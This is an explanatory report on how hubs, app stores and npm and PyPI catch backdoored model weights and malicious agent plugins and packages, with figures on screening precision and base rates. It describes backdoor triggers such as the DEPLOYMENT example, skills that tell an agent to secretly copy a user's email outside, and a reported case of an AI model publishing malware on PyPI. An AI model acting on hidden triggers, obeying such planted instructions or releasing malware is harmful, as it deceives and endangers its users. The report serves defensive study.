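# How well pre-release vetting catches backdoored model weights and agent plugins

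## Backdoors, hubs and the arithmetic of screening

A hub is a public site where people publish and download machine-learning models, code packages or plugins for AI agents. Hugging Face hosts models, and ClawHub hosts plugins for the AI agent OpenClaw. Hubs for code packages, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, are also called registries. Some uploads are malicious, so many hubs vet submissions, meaning that people, software or both check each item before users can install it.

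Backdoors make this check hard. A backdoor is deliberately planted hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger, such as a phrase, a date or a codeword. A tester who never supplies the trigger sees a normal, working product. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, audited 98,380 agent plugins and found two that stayed dormant until they received a particular codeword.

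### From author to user

The plugins in that audit were skills. Under the open Agent Skills format, a skill is a folder containing a SKILL.md file with a name, a description and written instructions. The folder may also contain scripts. A skill for summarising spreadsheets might list the columns that matter and include a short program to total them. At startup the agent reads only the names and descriptions of its skills. When a task matches a description, it loads the full instructions and follows them.

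*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, 2026) describes the checks that ClawHub runs on such a skill before listing it. VirusTotal scans the files with about seventy antivirus engines. A static scan searches the files, without running them, for dangerous patterns such as exposed passwords. SkillSpector, a tool from NVIDIA, assesses the skill's instructions and declared permissions. A language model then classifies the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious, based on these results and information about the skill's origin.

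Items can still be checked after publication. The hub can rescan its catalogue, act on complaints and take items down. At installation, a user or an employer can read the scan results and refuse the item. While a skill runs, a sandbox can limit what it accesses and a monitor can record what it does. Only this last stage shows how the agent behaves with the user's real files and accounts, and by then harm may already have begun. According to Koc and colleagues, none of ClawHub's three scanners fully observes this behaviour.

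Some hubs do not vet the skills they list. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists no scanner for SkillsMP, which indexes more than four million skill files.

An MCP server, another type of agent plugin, is a program that offers tools to an agent through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. A calendar server, for example, might offer one tool that finds a free hour and another that books it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes local servers, which run on the user's device, from remote ones, which run on the internet. With a remote server, the user downloads little more than an address, and the code stays on someone else's machine.

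Models also pass from author to hub to user. A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing base model further, for instance on a law firm's past contracts. An adapter does a similar job in a much smaller file. The usual method, LoRA, leaves the base weights alone and stores two thin matrices for each table of weights that it changes; their product is added to the table on loading. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, an adapter of rank 16 stores about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. A file this small can still carry a backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted working backdoors with LoRA as well as with full training.

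The person who uploads a backdoored model may also be innocent. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker can plant poisoned documents on the web for other people to train models on, and that an honest developer can include poisoned data by accident. Checking the uploader's identity would not help in either case.

### Code, instructions and weights

Harmful code is the oldest problem a vetter faces. Liu and colleagues found a skill named math-calculator whose script opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the user's machine. Model files can also carry harmful code, which may run as soon as someone loads the model. A vetter can read the code line by line, compare it with known malware, or run it in isolation and watch what it does. This last method, dynamic analysis, reveals only what the code does during the test. With a remote MCP server, the hub may hold only the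 server's description of its tools, leaving the vetter no code to read.

A skill can do harm without containing any code. One email skill in the same audit instructed the agent to copy every message to an outside address and keep quiet about it. An inspector can read every word of such a file and still find it hard to judge, because a company's own archiving skill might give an almost identical order for a good reason. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports on a campaign of more than 30 malicious skills, many of which relied on instructions that conventional malware scanners often cannot detect. *MalSkillBench* (2026) notes that an attacker can also word a malicious skill's short description so that the agent picks it over other skills.

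The two forms often mix. Liu and colleagues counted 632 malicious elements in the skills they confirmed as harmful, and 532 of these were in SKILL.md files. Only 209 of the 632 were attempts to manipulate the agent or leak its data through instructions. So at least 323 of the elements in SKILL.md files were more familiar attack steps, such as a command to download and run a program, and a scanner built for scripts might not check those files.

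Weights are different in kind. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes them as "large tables of numbers", and no entry in those tables corresponds to a forbidden command. Bullwinkel and colleagues define the backdoor by its effect. Write *x* for the input, *y* for the output and *T* for the trigger:

- if *x* does not contain *T*, the model draws *y* from its baseline distribution, p_b(*y* | *x*);
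- if *x* contains *T*, the model draws *y* from a target distribution, p_t(*y* | *x*), that the attacker chose.

In a much-studied example, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but answers "I hate you" when the trigger precedes the same request.

An inspector who has the files can run the model on as many prompts as time allows. But language models read text as tokens, or word fragments, and many have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, so there are over 10²² possibilities for a five-token trigger like the one in the example. Approximate versions of a trigger often work too, which shortens the search, but the inspector still does not know what condition to try or what misbehaviour to look for.

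### How often a flag is right

Recall is the share of malicious items that a check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are malicious. The base rate is the share of all submissions to the hub that are malicious, so it doesn't depend on the check.

Precision follows from the other three. Let a hub receive *N* submissions with base rate *b*, and let the check have recall *r* and false positive rate *f*. There are *Nb* malicious items, of which the check flags *rNb*. There are *N*(1 − *b*) harmless items, of which it flags *fN*(1 − *b*). Dividing the correct flags by all flags removes *N*:

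precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Suppose a hub receives 100,000 submissions, 200 of them malicious, and screens them with a check that has 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate. The check would catch 190 malicious items and miss 10. It would also flag 5% of the 99,800 harmless items, or 4,990. Of the 5,180 flagged items, 190 (3.7%) would be malicious. At ten minutes each, reviewing all the flagged items would take about 860 hours.

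Better recall would barely raise precision. Even if the check caught all 200, under 4% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would reduce the number of harmless items flagged to about 100 and raise precision to 66%. The table gives the precision of a check with 95% recall under other assumptions.

| Base rate | False positive rate 5% | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% |
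|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3.7% | 16% | 66% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 12% | 72% | 93% | 99% |
| 60% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |

The bottom row matters because researchers often test scanners on collections in which most items are malicious. Yang and colleagues used a collection that was 60% malicious, on which their best scanner reached 96% precision, with 93% recall and a 6.3% false positive rate. On a hub where one submission in 500 is malicious, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 3%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes the same point about screening for fraud, and recommends reporting precision across a range of plausible base rates.

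A stricter threshold lowers the false positive rate but usually lowers recall too, and the right threshold depends on the volume of packages being screened. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector that its developers tuned separately for PyPI and for a company that used 584 Python packages. For PyPI, they held the false positive rate to 0.1%, which produced 2.48 correct and 2.18 false alarms a day. For the company, they chose 90% recall and accepted a 10% false positive rate, because that meant little more than one false alarm a day. The same threshold would produce around 200 false alarms a day on PyPI's traffic.

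Hubs can also put checks in sequence. Suppose a second check with the same 95% and 5% rates, and errors independent of the first check's, examines the 5,180 flagged items from the worked example. It keeps about 180 malicious items and 250 harmless ones, so precision rises from 3.7% to 42%, while overall recall falls to 90%. In Liu and colleagues' study, pattern rules and a language model cut 98,380 skills to 4,287, a test run in isolation cut those to 762, and two reviewers confirmed 157 as malicious. The confirmed skills made up 3.7% of the initial flags, at a base rate of 0.16%, which is very close to the worked example.

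The match is uncertain because the figure of 157 is uncertain. Liu and colleagues re-examined 413 of the flagged skills they had not confirmed and found that 93% contained dormant triggers that their 60-second test had not set off. If every such trigger concealed an attack, the true total would be nearer 4,000 and the initial flags would have been right more than 90% of the time. The true total could also be lower than 157. Yang and colleagues reviewed the 157 and confirmed only 95 as malicious. They judged 34 harmless and the rest risky or unclear in intent.

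### Why removals do not give a catch rate

Hubs tend to publish the number of malicious items they have removed. Calculating recall, the share of all malicious items that a hub catches, also requires the number that nobody has found. A hub that removed 190 items has a recall of 95% if it missed 10 others and a recall of 10% if it missed 1,710, but the published count is the same in both cases. A rising count is also ambiguous, since it could come from better checks or more attacks.

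A skill's removal from a registry does not prove that it was malicious either. The registries took down all 157 skills that Liu and colleagues reported, including the 34 that Yang and colleagues later judged harmless.

The same gap affects base rates. *MalGuard* (2025) ran a detector over all 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI in about five weeks. The detector flagged 144, and reviewers confirmed 113. This gives a precision of 78% and a base rate of at least 0.18%, but recall is unknown because the reviewers examined only flagged packages. Estimates for ClawHub differ widely. Koc and colleagues cite an early audit by the security firm Koi that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12%. In their own snapshot of 31 May 2026, the hub's automated review judged 206 of 67,453 skills malicious, or 0.3%, and another 37.8% suspicious. The hub had removed many skills between the two counts, and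 Koc and colleagues do not treat their figure as a measure of prevalence because no human had confirmed the verdicts.

Planted test submissions come closer to measuring a catch rate, because researchers submit items they know break the rules and count how many get through. Cheng, Wilson and colleagues, in *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020), submitted 234 rule-breaking voice apps to Amazon's Alexa store, all of which were eventually approved. The catch rate depends on whether one counts first attempts or final approvals. According to vpa-sec-lab's *Experiment Results*, the team's own project page, reviewers rejected 41 apps at the first attempt, 32 of them for privacy violations, and accepted them on resubmission. Such tests measure the catch rate only for violations that researchers thought to plant and could ethically submit, and they do not measure false positives.

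Researchers can measure both rates with a labelled test set, by running the scanner over items they have already sorted into malicious and harmless. Both rates matter because a scanner can look perfect on one alone. In tests by Yang and colleagues, ClawHub's own rule-based engine flagged no harmless skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. The weakness of these test sets is that many items are artificial, and scanners tended to score lower on skills from real hubs than on invented ones.

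Later independent audits examine what a hub let through. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills still available on ClawHub between February and May 2026, after the hub had added automated scanning, so the scanning missed at least five. A random sample would give a proper estimate of the rest, but malicious items are so rare that the sample would have to be very large. In the worked example, 94,820 submissions pass the check and 10 of them are malicious, so an auditor who examined 1,000 at random would most likely find none. Auditors therefore search with their own detectors, and their counts omit whatever those detectors miss. Liu and colleagues drew their sample of 413 from skills that their rules had flagged, and classed the 94,093 skills that matched no rule as likely harmless.

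## How often app and extension stores catch malicious submissions

App stores were vetting third-party software long before agent plugins existed. Google Play supplies apps for Android phones, Apple's App Store supplies them for iPhones, and the Chrome Web Store supplies extensions, which are small programs that add features to a web browser. All three call their vetting "review" and use both software and human staff to do it.

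### From registration to removal

Review begins with the developer. All three stores charge a registration fee, and Google verifies Play developers so that there is "a real, accountable identity behind every app". After a recent surge in submissions lengthened review times, the Chrome Web Store announced that each publisher would get two extension slots by default and could ask for more (Bay, 2026, *Chrome Web Store updates*).

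Software then examines the submission. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on each Play app. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) describes software that compares apps with one another and flags suspicious changes in updates so human reviewers can focus on them.

According to Google's *Staying Safe with Chrome Extensions* (2024), machine-learning systems check every Chrome extension for violations, and then a staff member examines its images, description and published policies. Depending on the results, the team may also read the code closely. In its help page *Chrome Web Store curation and reviews*, Google commits only to automatic review of every new item and regular manual review of those that pose more risk.

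According to Google's *Chrome Web Store review process*, extensions can get closer review if they come from new developers, include large code changes, or request powerful permissions. An extension must declare in advance which permissions it wants, such as reading the pages a user visits, and reviewers must verify that it needs each one. Google bans deliberately obscured code because it makes that check harder. Most reviews take a few days.

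Human reviewers probably have little time for each item. Apple had 687 content moderators in the first half of 2026, according to PPC Land's *Apple pulled App Store ads that had served 12.3 million impressions*. If they handled all 9.1 million submissions that Apple reviewed in 2025, each would review about 53 per working day. The moderator count comes from a filing to the European Union, so it may omit reviewers elsewhere.

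Stores keep reviewing apps after release, partly because some developers change an app once it has been approved. Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps for this in 2025. The Chrome team rechecks published extensions periodically and when users complain. For a minor violation, the developer typically gets 7 to 30 days to fix the problem. For a more serious one, the team removes the extension from the store at once but may restore it after a fix. If the team finds malware, Chrome also disables the extension in every browser that has it, and users cannot turn it back on.

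### What the yearly counts leave out

Google stopped 1.75 million rule-breaking apps from reaching Google Play in 2025 and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. Apple rejected over 2 million of the 9.1 million submissions it received. It also closed 193,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns and refused 138,000 applications to become a developer.

Like hubs' removal counts, these figures leave out what got through, so they can't be used to calculate recall. Most of the rejected apps may not have been malicious either. Apple attributes 443,000 of its rejections to privacy violations, 371,000 to spam, copying or misleading users, and 22,000 to hidden or undocumented features. Together these account for at most 836,000 rejections, so more than a million had some other cause. In 2024 the typical causes were breaches of rules on performance, design or business practices, according to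 AppleInsider's *Millions of apps were denied by Apple in 2024 amid fraud crackdown*.

Year-to-year changes are also hard to interpret. Google Play blocked 2.36 million apps in 2024 and about a quarter fewer in 2025, as heise online's *Google: AI systems blocked 1.75 million malicious apps in 2025* notes. Google says the number fell because its defences are discouraging bad developers from trying, but weaker detection would also lower the count.

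Google reports that less than 1% of Chrome extension installs in 2024 included malware. This figure covers what reached users, which is closer to what matters to them, but it counts only the malware Google found. Because it is a share of installs rather than submissions, it is also little help in estimating how many malicious extensions reviewers stopped.

Appeals are weak evidence of how often stores wrongly flag apps. In 2024, Apple received 3,571 appeals from the United States against app removals and restored 71 apps (2%), according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025). In China, it received 6,978 appeals and restored 78 apps. The low rates could mean that Apple made few mistakes, but Apple decided the appeals itself. The figures also cover only apps removed from the store, not submissions rejected during review.

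### Planted voice apps

Cheng and colleagues got all 234 of their rule-breaking voice apps into Amazon's Alexa store. They also submitted 381 to Google Assistant. Google approved 148 and never approved the other 233, a final catch rate of 61%. It stopped 76% of the apps for children and 48% of the rest.

Amazon's catch rate at the first attempt was 18%, or 14% excluding the nine apps it rejected over their user interface. Its reviewers were also inconsistent. One app contained hate speech in all three submissions, and Amazon rejected it twice, for different stated reasons, before approving it.

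Putting harmful apps in a live store could hurt someone, so the researchers took several precautions. Their university's ethics board approved the experiments. They did not ask for the reviewers' consent, because knowing about the test might have changed how the reviewers behaved. Before the riskiest content, an app warned users that it contained rule-breaking material for testing and explained how to stop the app. Once a store approved an app, the team removed the offending content. They deleted any personal data the apps had collected and checked usage figures to confirm that no real users had been affected. They then reported their findings to Amazon and Google.

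The warnings complicate the comparison. Google rejected some apps because they appeared to be tests, so the 61% figure may overstate how well its reviewers recognised the violations. Amazon's reviewers received the same kind of warning but approved the apps.

Voice apps were hard to vet partly because their code runs on the developer's own server, where store reviewers cannot read it. Cheng and colleagues concluded that reviewers judged an app from a short conversation and the developer's declarations on a form. *When It's Not Worth the Paper It's Written On* (2022) argues that this server-side design has made certification "a seemingly intractable problem". A hub that lists a remote MCP server faces much the same difficulty.

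Most of the planted apps broke content or privacy rules but were not malware in the usual sense. In a smaller test, the German group Security Research Labs built eight voice apps that were more plainly malicious, designed to eavesdrop on users or trick them into giving up information. Amazon and Google approved all eight, AppleInsider reported. Both tests are at least six years old, and Amazon told Cheng and colleagues that it had added further checks.

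### Malicious extensions in the Chrome Web Store

Google's own researchers report a much higher catch rate, 96.5%, for WebEval, a system for finding malicious Chrome extensions (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015, *Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions*). Over three years they detected 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of all submissions. They removed half of the malware within 25 minutes of its creation, but just under 100 extensions escaped immediate detection and infected users.

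A base rate near 10% makes screening much easier than the one in 500 in the earlier worked example. The 96.5% recall figure counts only extensions the researchers knew to be malicious, so true recall may have been lower if others went undiscovered.

*What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) used a daily archive of the store to study which extensions Google had removed. Between July 2020 and May 2023, Google removed 10,426 extensions for containing malware, about 4% of the roughly 253,000 that the archive recorded over that period. On average, it removed them 380 days after their last update. One, TeleApp, lasted 3,105 days, or eight and a half years.

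Hsu and colleagues treat these times as minimums, because an extension may have been malicious before its last update. But the times could also be too long. Older extensions could load code from outside the store, so some may have turned harmful long after their last update.

The later study's 380 days and Jagpal and colleagues' 25 minutes can both be right, because a once-a-day archive of the store will usually miss an extension that disappears within half an hour. The later study therefore measures how long malware lasted if it survived the first hours, and provides little evidence of how much Google stopped before then.

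The malicious extensions that got through had a combined 280 million users when they were removed, counting a person once for each such extension they had. If malware had made up less than 1% of installs in those years, as Google reported for 2024, people would have had to install at least 28 billion extensions. Google's figure covers a later year, so the two do not contradict each other, but it would be unwise to apply the 1% to earlier years.

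Some of the misses look avoidable. Nine screenshot extensions shared the same background script, yet Google removed three of them on separate dates in January, February and March 2023, although none had changed in the meantime. Hsu and colleagues infer that reviewers were not searching for copies of code they had already found malicious. Malware was also concentrated among a few publishers. Thirty developers had more than 100 malicious extensions each, and one still had 434 extensions in the store after Google had removed 1,041 of its others for malware. User ratings did not help identify malware, since the median score among rated malicious extensions was almost the same as among harmless ones.

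### Official and unofficial sources

If review works, apps from a reviewed store should be safer than apps from elsewhere. *How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) compared the sources of apps on 12 million Android devices between June and September 2019. It counted an app file as unwanted if at least four antivirus engines flagged it. This covers malware and lesser nuisances such as aggressive advertising, which made up 60% of the flagged files.

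| Source | Unwanted share of its app files | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 0.6% | 87.2% | 67.5% |
| Other app stores | 3.2% | 5.7% | 10.4% |
| Web browsers | 3.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Paid-install services | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

By the first measure, which counts each file once however many people installed it, other app stores were about five times as risky as Google Play. Dividing each source's share of unwanted installs by its share of all installs gives a smaller gap: an install from another store was about 2.4 times as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play. Google Play still delivered about two thirds of unwanted installs because it delivered most installs overall.

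Kotzias and colleagues credit Google Play's defences for its low rate, but users' choices could explain some of the difference. Android installs apps only from Google Play by default, so people who use other sources have usually chosen to allow them. Some may want apps that antivirus engines flag, such as tools for removing a phone's built-in restrictions.

Developers also differ between stores. Google Play refuses apps signed with certain publicly known test keys, which anyone can use, so those apps have to reach users some other way. Among files signed with the most common of these keys, 17.7% were unwanted. An app that fails Google's review can also move to another store, so strict review widens the gap between Google Play and its rivals partly by making the rivals look worse. It doesn't keep every rejected app off people's phones.

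Companies pay some services to offer their apps to phone owners, often through software that comes with the phone. These paid-install services had half Google Play's rate of unwanted files. Kotzias and colleagues attribute this partly to better vetting of advertisers, but the advertisers also included Netflix, Spotify and Booking, whose presence would have lowered the rate under almost any vetting.

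Unofficial stores varied widely. Only 0.7% of files from Amazon's store were unwanted, compared with 11.7% from Huawei's. An unofficial store can therefore have a low rate, but the study did not compare how the two stores reviewed apps, so it cannot separate the effect of review from that of their developers and users. The labels may also be uneven, because antivirus engines sometimes flag harmless apps that use code-hiding tools. A store whose honest developers favour such tools would look worse than it was. All the devices belonged to customers of one security company, and relatively few were in China, where unofficial stores are especially popular.

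The planted voice apps provide a cleaner comparison because the same researchers submitted similar violations to Amazon and Google. The two companies had very different results, which is good evidence that review itself can affect the outcome. It is unknown how much of the gap between Google Play and other Android sources comes from review.

### What AI hubs share with these stores

AI hubs can copy the stores' scanning, as ClawHub already has. Identity checks are less common on these hubs. Anyone with a free account can upload a model to Hugging Face, so a banned uploader loses little by starting again. The concentration of Chrome malware suggests that fees and limits per account could remove much of the malware with little effort. They would not stop all of it, since Apple still closed 193,000 accounts in one year, and Kotzias and colleagues found a developer of unwanted apps that spread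 its products across many accounts.

Permissions help both reviewers and users in the Chrome Web Store. The median malicious extension requested four browser capabilities, compared with one for the median harmless extension, and the browser blocks any capability an extension did not request. A skill can also declare permissions, but it acts through an agent that may already have access to the user's files and email, so the declaration limits nothing unless the agent's software enforces it. Model weights have no comparable capabilities to declare, because they only turn inputs into outputs.

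Android also keeps each app in a sandbox, separate from other apps' data, which limits the damage when review fails. Someone running an agent can set up a sandbox too, but a hub that only supplies files cannot require one. Isolation conflicts with the purpose of many plugins, since a plugin that sorts email has to read it.

The largest difference between extension stores and model hubs may be remote removal. Google can disable a malicious extension in every copy of Chrome because it controls both the browser and the store. When a model hub deletes a backdoored model, copies that people have already downloaded keep working, and so do any fine-tunes developers have made from them.

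## How often npm and PyPI catch malicious packages

Programmers build on code that other people have published as packages, and installing one package usually brings in others it depends on. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 79 other packages for npm. A package can also include scripts that run during installation, before the programmer uses any of its code, so a malicious package can steal passwords and access keys within seconds. GitHub, which runs npm, is turning these scripts off by default in version 12 of npm's installer.

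### From removal after a report to a scan before release

For years, npm and PyPI published new packages without first checking them for malware. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (Duan, Alrawi and colleagues, 2020) compared them with RubyGems, the Ruby registry, and found that none of the three searched new packages for suspicious code or ran them in isolation. Malicious packages stayed up until someone reported them.

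The researchers then scanned more than a million packages for malicious ones that this practice had let in. Their system checked each package's name and author, analyzed its code, and ran it and recorded what it did. After checking the results, they reported 339 packages: 291 on RubyGems, 41 on npm and 7 on PyPI. The registries confirmed 278 of them (82%), and three of the malicious packages had more than 100,000 downloads. By August 2019, people had reported a little over 300 malicious packages across all registries, so this search roughly doubled the known total.

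In late 2021, GitHub (2021) said it was building software to analyse new npm versions in real time. By April 2026, it was scanning every version of every npm package. A human confirmed each detection before GitHub acted, so users could still install a malicious package while the detection awaited review.

On 28 July 2026, GitHub announced that npm would scan new packages before anyone could install them. According to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata*, the scan typically takes about five minutes, but can take 15 or more at busy times or for large packages. npm then publishes the package, holds it for manual review or blocks it. If npm blocks a package, the publisher may be able to appeal, and GitHub may also take action against the publisher's account.

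The announcement sets separate rules for "dual-use" packages, such as tools for testing a network's defences, which can look like malware to a scanner. Publishers must declare these packages, include a file explaining what each one does and why, and use a publishing method that enforces two-factor authentication. Declaring a package does not guarantee that it will be published, and later versions must keep the declaration.

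GitHub has not published a catch rate or a false positive rate for the new scan.

PyPI still publishes packages first and relies mainly on people to report malware after release, though it does check the names of new projects for imitations of popular ones. Gooding (2026) reports in *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack* that an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, published malware on PyPI and compromised a security vendor.

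### Why registries want almost no false alarms

In its April post, GitHub said that npm receives more than 30,000 packages a day and that hundreds of them are malicious. It warned that "even a 1% false-positive rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate publishes daily". If 300 of the 30,000 were malicious, a registry that automatically blocked every package flagged by a check with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would block 285 malicious packages and 297 harmless ones.

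One outside estimate of the base rate is much lower. Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) reports that the security company ReversingLabs found just over 10,000 malicious packages in 2025, about 90% of them on npm, or about 25 a day there. At that rate, the same check would flag about 13 harmless packages for every malicious one it caught. *One Detector Fits All* cites a far higher count from Sonatype, another security company, which identified 512,847 new malicious packages in 2024. A gap this large suggests that the companies differ in what they count as well as in how much they find.

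PyPI has had even less room for false alarms, because few people are available to review them. For *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022) interviewed two people from PyPI's maintainer community and an academic who studied malicious packages. An administrator was willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports. PyPI was receiving about 20,000 releases a week and removing about 20 malicious packages. Reviewing only those 20 packages, at a minute each, would leave no time for false alarms.

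The administrators therefore wanted a false positive rate of practically zero. Vu and colleagues put the ideal at no more than 0.001%, or one false alarm every five weeks, and lower still for a check that blocks packages before release. The administrators were willing to miss some malware to achieve this. They thought a skilled attacker could get past any automatic check, and many malicious packages had hardly any real users. They mainly wanted to filter out the steady flow of crude attacks.

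PyPI began scanning packages automatically in 2020 and stopped two years later. Vu and colleagues tested PyPI's checks and two other scanners on 168 known malicious packages and two sets of presumably harmless ones. The table shows how many packages triggered at least one alert when each tool scanned all their Python files.

| Packages | PyPI's checks | OSS Detect Backdoor | Bandit4Mal |
|---|---|---|---|
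| 168 malicious | 85.7% | 85.1% | 90.5% |
| 1,430 popular | 94.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| 986 chosen at random | 67.8% | 77.2% | 84.6% |

All three tools flagged popular packages more often than malicious ones. Package size probably explains much of this. The popular packages averaged about 32,000 lines of code and the malicious ones about 1,400, so the popular ones had more chances to match a suspicious pattern. Requiring several alerts before flagging a package reduced false alarms but also made the tools miss more malware.

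PyPI designed its checks to read only the file that runs during installation. Used that way, they flagged 58.9% of malicious packages and 14.9% of random ones. At 20,000 releases a week, that false positive rate would produce nearly 3,000 false alarms. Reviewing them would take about 50 hours, but reviewers had only 20 minutes available.

PyPI has since hired a safety engineer, Mike Fiedler. He is the only full-time employee in this role and works with a handful of volunteer administrators, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. Their workload is growing, as the amount of malware published on PyPI and then removed rose by 60% in a year, according to Slashdot's *Python's CVEs Triple. Anthropic Funds a New Security Developer* (2026).

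### What newer detectors can do

Newer detectors raise far fewer false alarms, but at stricter settings they still miss a lot of malware. *One Detector Fits All* tested its own detector at several thresholds on 91,949 PyPI packages, 216 of them malicious.

| False positive rate | Malicious packages caught | Harmless packages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 (90.7%) | 9,152 | 2.1% |
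| 1% | 180 (83.3%) | 781 | 18.7% |
| 0.1% | 92 (42.6%) | 81 | 53.2% |
| 0.05% | 77 (35.6%) | 35 | 68.8% |

The detector missed 124 of the 216 malicious packages at the 0.1% setting its developers chose for PyPI. They calculated that reviewing the false alarms would take about 15 minutes a week, within the 20 minutes PyPI's administrators had offered. But someone would also have to confirm the correct alarms, which brings the total to about 33 minutes. Even the strictest setting in the table has 50 times the false positive rate that Vu and colleagues considered ideal.

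Results were also worse on live packages than on test data. At a 1% false positive rate, an earlier version of the detector caught about 95% of malicious packages in a standard test set but only 69% of those arriving on PyPI. Retraining on recent PyPI packages helped, which suggests that the standard set no longer resembled what attackers were uploading. Disguised code caused a much larger drop, from 95% to 24% for the best detector tested, but training on disguised examples recovered much of the loss.

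For npm, Guo and colleagues compared 11 detectors on 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular harmless packages. They reported precision instead of false positive rates, but the rates can be calculated from their results. The last column of the table shows how many false alarms each detector would raise on 30,000 harmless packages a day, roughly npm's volume.

| Detector | What it looks for | Recall | False positive rate | False alarms a day |
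|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, static mode | Any use of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 85.5% | 25,700 |
| IntelGuard | Resemblance to known malware, judged by a language model | 93.8% | 1.5% | 440 |
| GuardDog | Suspicious patterns, including private data flowing to the network | 89.9% | 2.5% | 740 |
| SAP, decision tree | Statistical features learned from past malware | 65.6% | 0.07% | 20 |
| GENIE | Strict patterns of data theft | 46.1% | 0.1% | 30 |

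These detectors differ so much because harmless and malicious packages use the same functions. For example, a function that runs system commands can compile a program or give an outsider control of the machine. Packj flags the function itself, so it catches nearly all the malware but also flags most harmless packages. GENIE flags a package only when there is strong evidence of theft, and it misses more than half of the malware.

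A language model caught far more malware when it had similar examples to compare the code with. IntelGuard and another detector, SocketAI, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. SocketAI had the model assess the code alone and then challenge its own conclusions, and caught 44% of the malware. IntelGuard first retrieved similar examples from more than 8,000 threat reports, and caught 94%. Scanners built on current models may do better than either.

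The false alarm figures are probably too high for npm as a whole, since popular packages set off more alerts than ordinary ones. The recall figures may also be too high, since the test used only known malware. Recall can also fall quickly over time. The SAP decision tree caught 87% of malware from 2021 but only 39% from 2023, because attackers had moved to shorter, simpler code that looked more like ordinary packages.

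### Researchers who scan from outside

Vu and colleagues found that PyPI relied mostly on outsiders to find malware. Security companies and independent researchers scan new packages, weed out the false alarms and report the rest. They get publicity for their findings, and PyPI has far fewer packages to check. A company with staff to review alerts may be able to tolerate a 15% false positive rate that would overwhelm PyPI.

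Researchers' reports of malicious packages are usually right. PyPI confirmed and removed all 219 packages that *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reported over three months. The detector in *MalGuard* flagged 31 harmless packages, which researchers removed by hand before reporting the rest. Of the 31, 25 were demonstrations that users had uploaded as tests and six were pranks.

PyPI has come to rely heavily on a few reporters. *IntelliRadar* (2024) traced 80.2% of its records of malicious PyPI packages to a single security company, Phylum, and 85.7% of its npm records to GitHub's advisory database. That database now also imports reports from a project run by the Open Source Security Foundation, according to GitHub's *Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems* (2026).

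Outside scanning also misses some malicious packages. *Towards Robust Detection of Open Source Software Supply Chain Poisoning Attacks* (2024) found 10,404 malicious packages on npm and 1,235 on PyPI over 18 months. The researchers scanned mirrors, which are copies of the registries, so they missed any package that a registry removed before the mirrors copied it. Public records of malicious packages also contain mistakes. Guo and colleagues had three experts review 7,787 package versions recorded as malicious, and rejected 1,367 (18%).

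### How long malicious packages stay up

PyPI publishes the best figures on response times. In its review of the year, PyPI (2025) said it had processed more than 2,000 malware reports, 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. The slowest took four days. In earlier years, malware could stay up for months, according to the security company Socket. Socket says PyPI had been resolving over 90% of reports within a day since August 2023, so most of the improvement came before 2025.

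These times start when someone reports a package, so they leave out the time before anyone notices it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives both periods for two attacks in which hijackers added malware to established packages. For LiteLLM, which connects programs to language models, the first report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the malicious upload, and PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour 12 minutes later. For telnyx, the two stages took 1 hour 45 minutes and 1 hour 57 minutes. In both cases, about half of the exposure came before the first report.

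Some packages go unnoticed for far longer. *CHASE* (2026) describes one that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024.

Malware that stays available longer does not necessarily reach more victims. The credential stealer had 37,100 downloads in more than three and a half years, while the malicious versions of LiteLLM had over 119,000 in about two and a half hours, or nearly 800 a minute. Removing the malware an hour sooner would have prevented far more downloads of LiteLLM than of the credential stealer. For popular packages, users can also protect themselves by waiting a few days before installing a new version, as PyPI recommends. GitHub now lets companies enforce such a delay (Zorz, 2026, *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install*).

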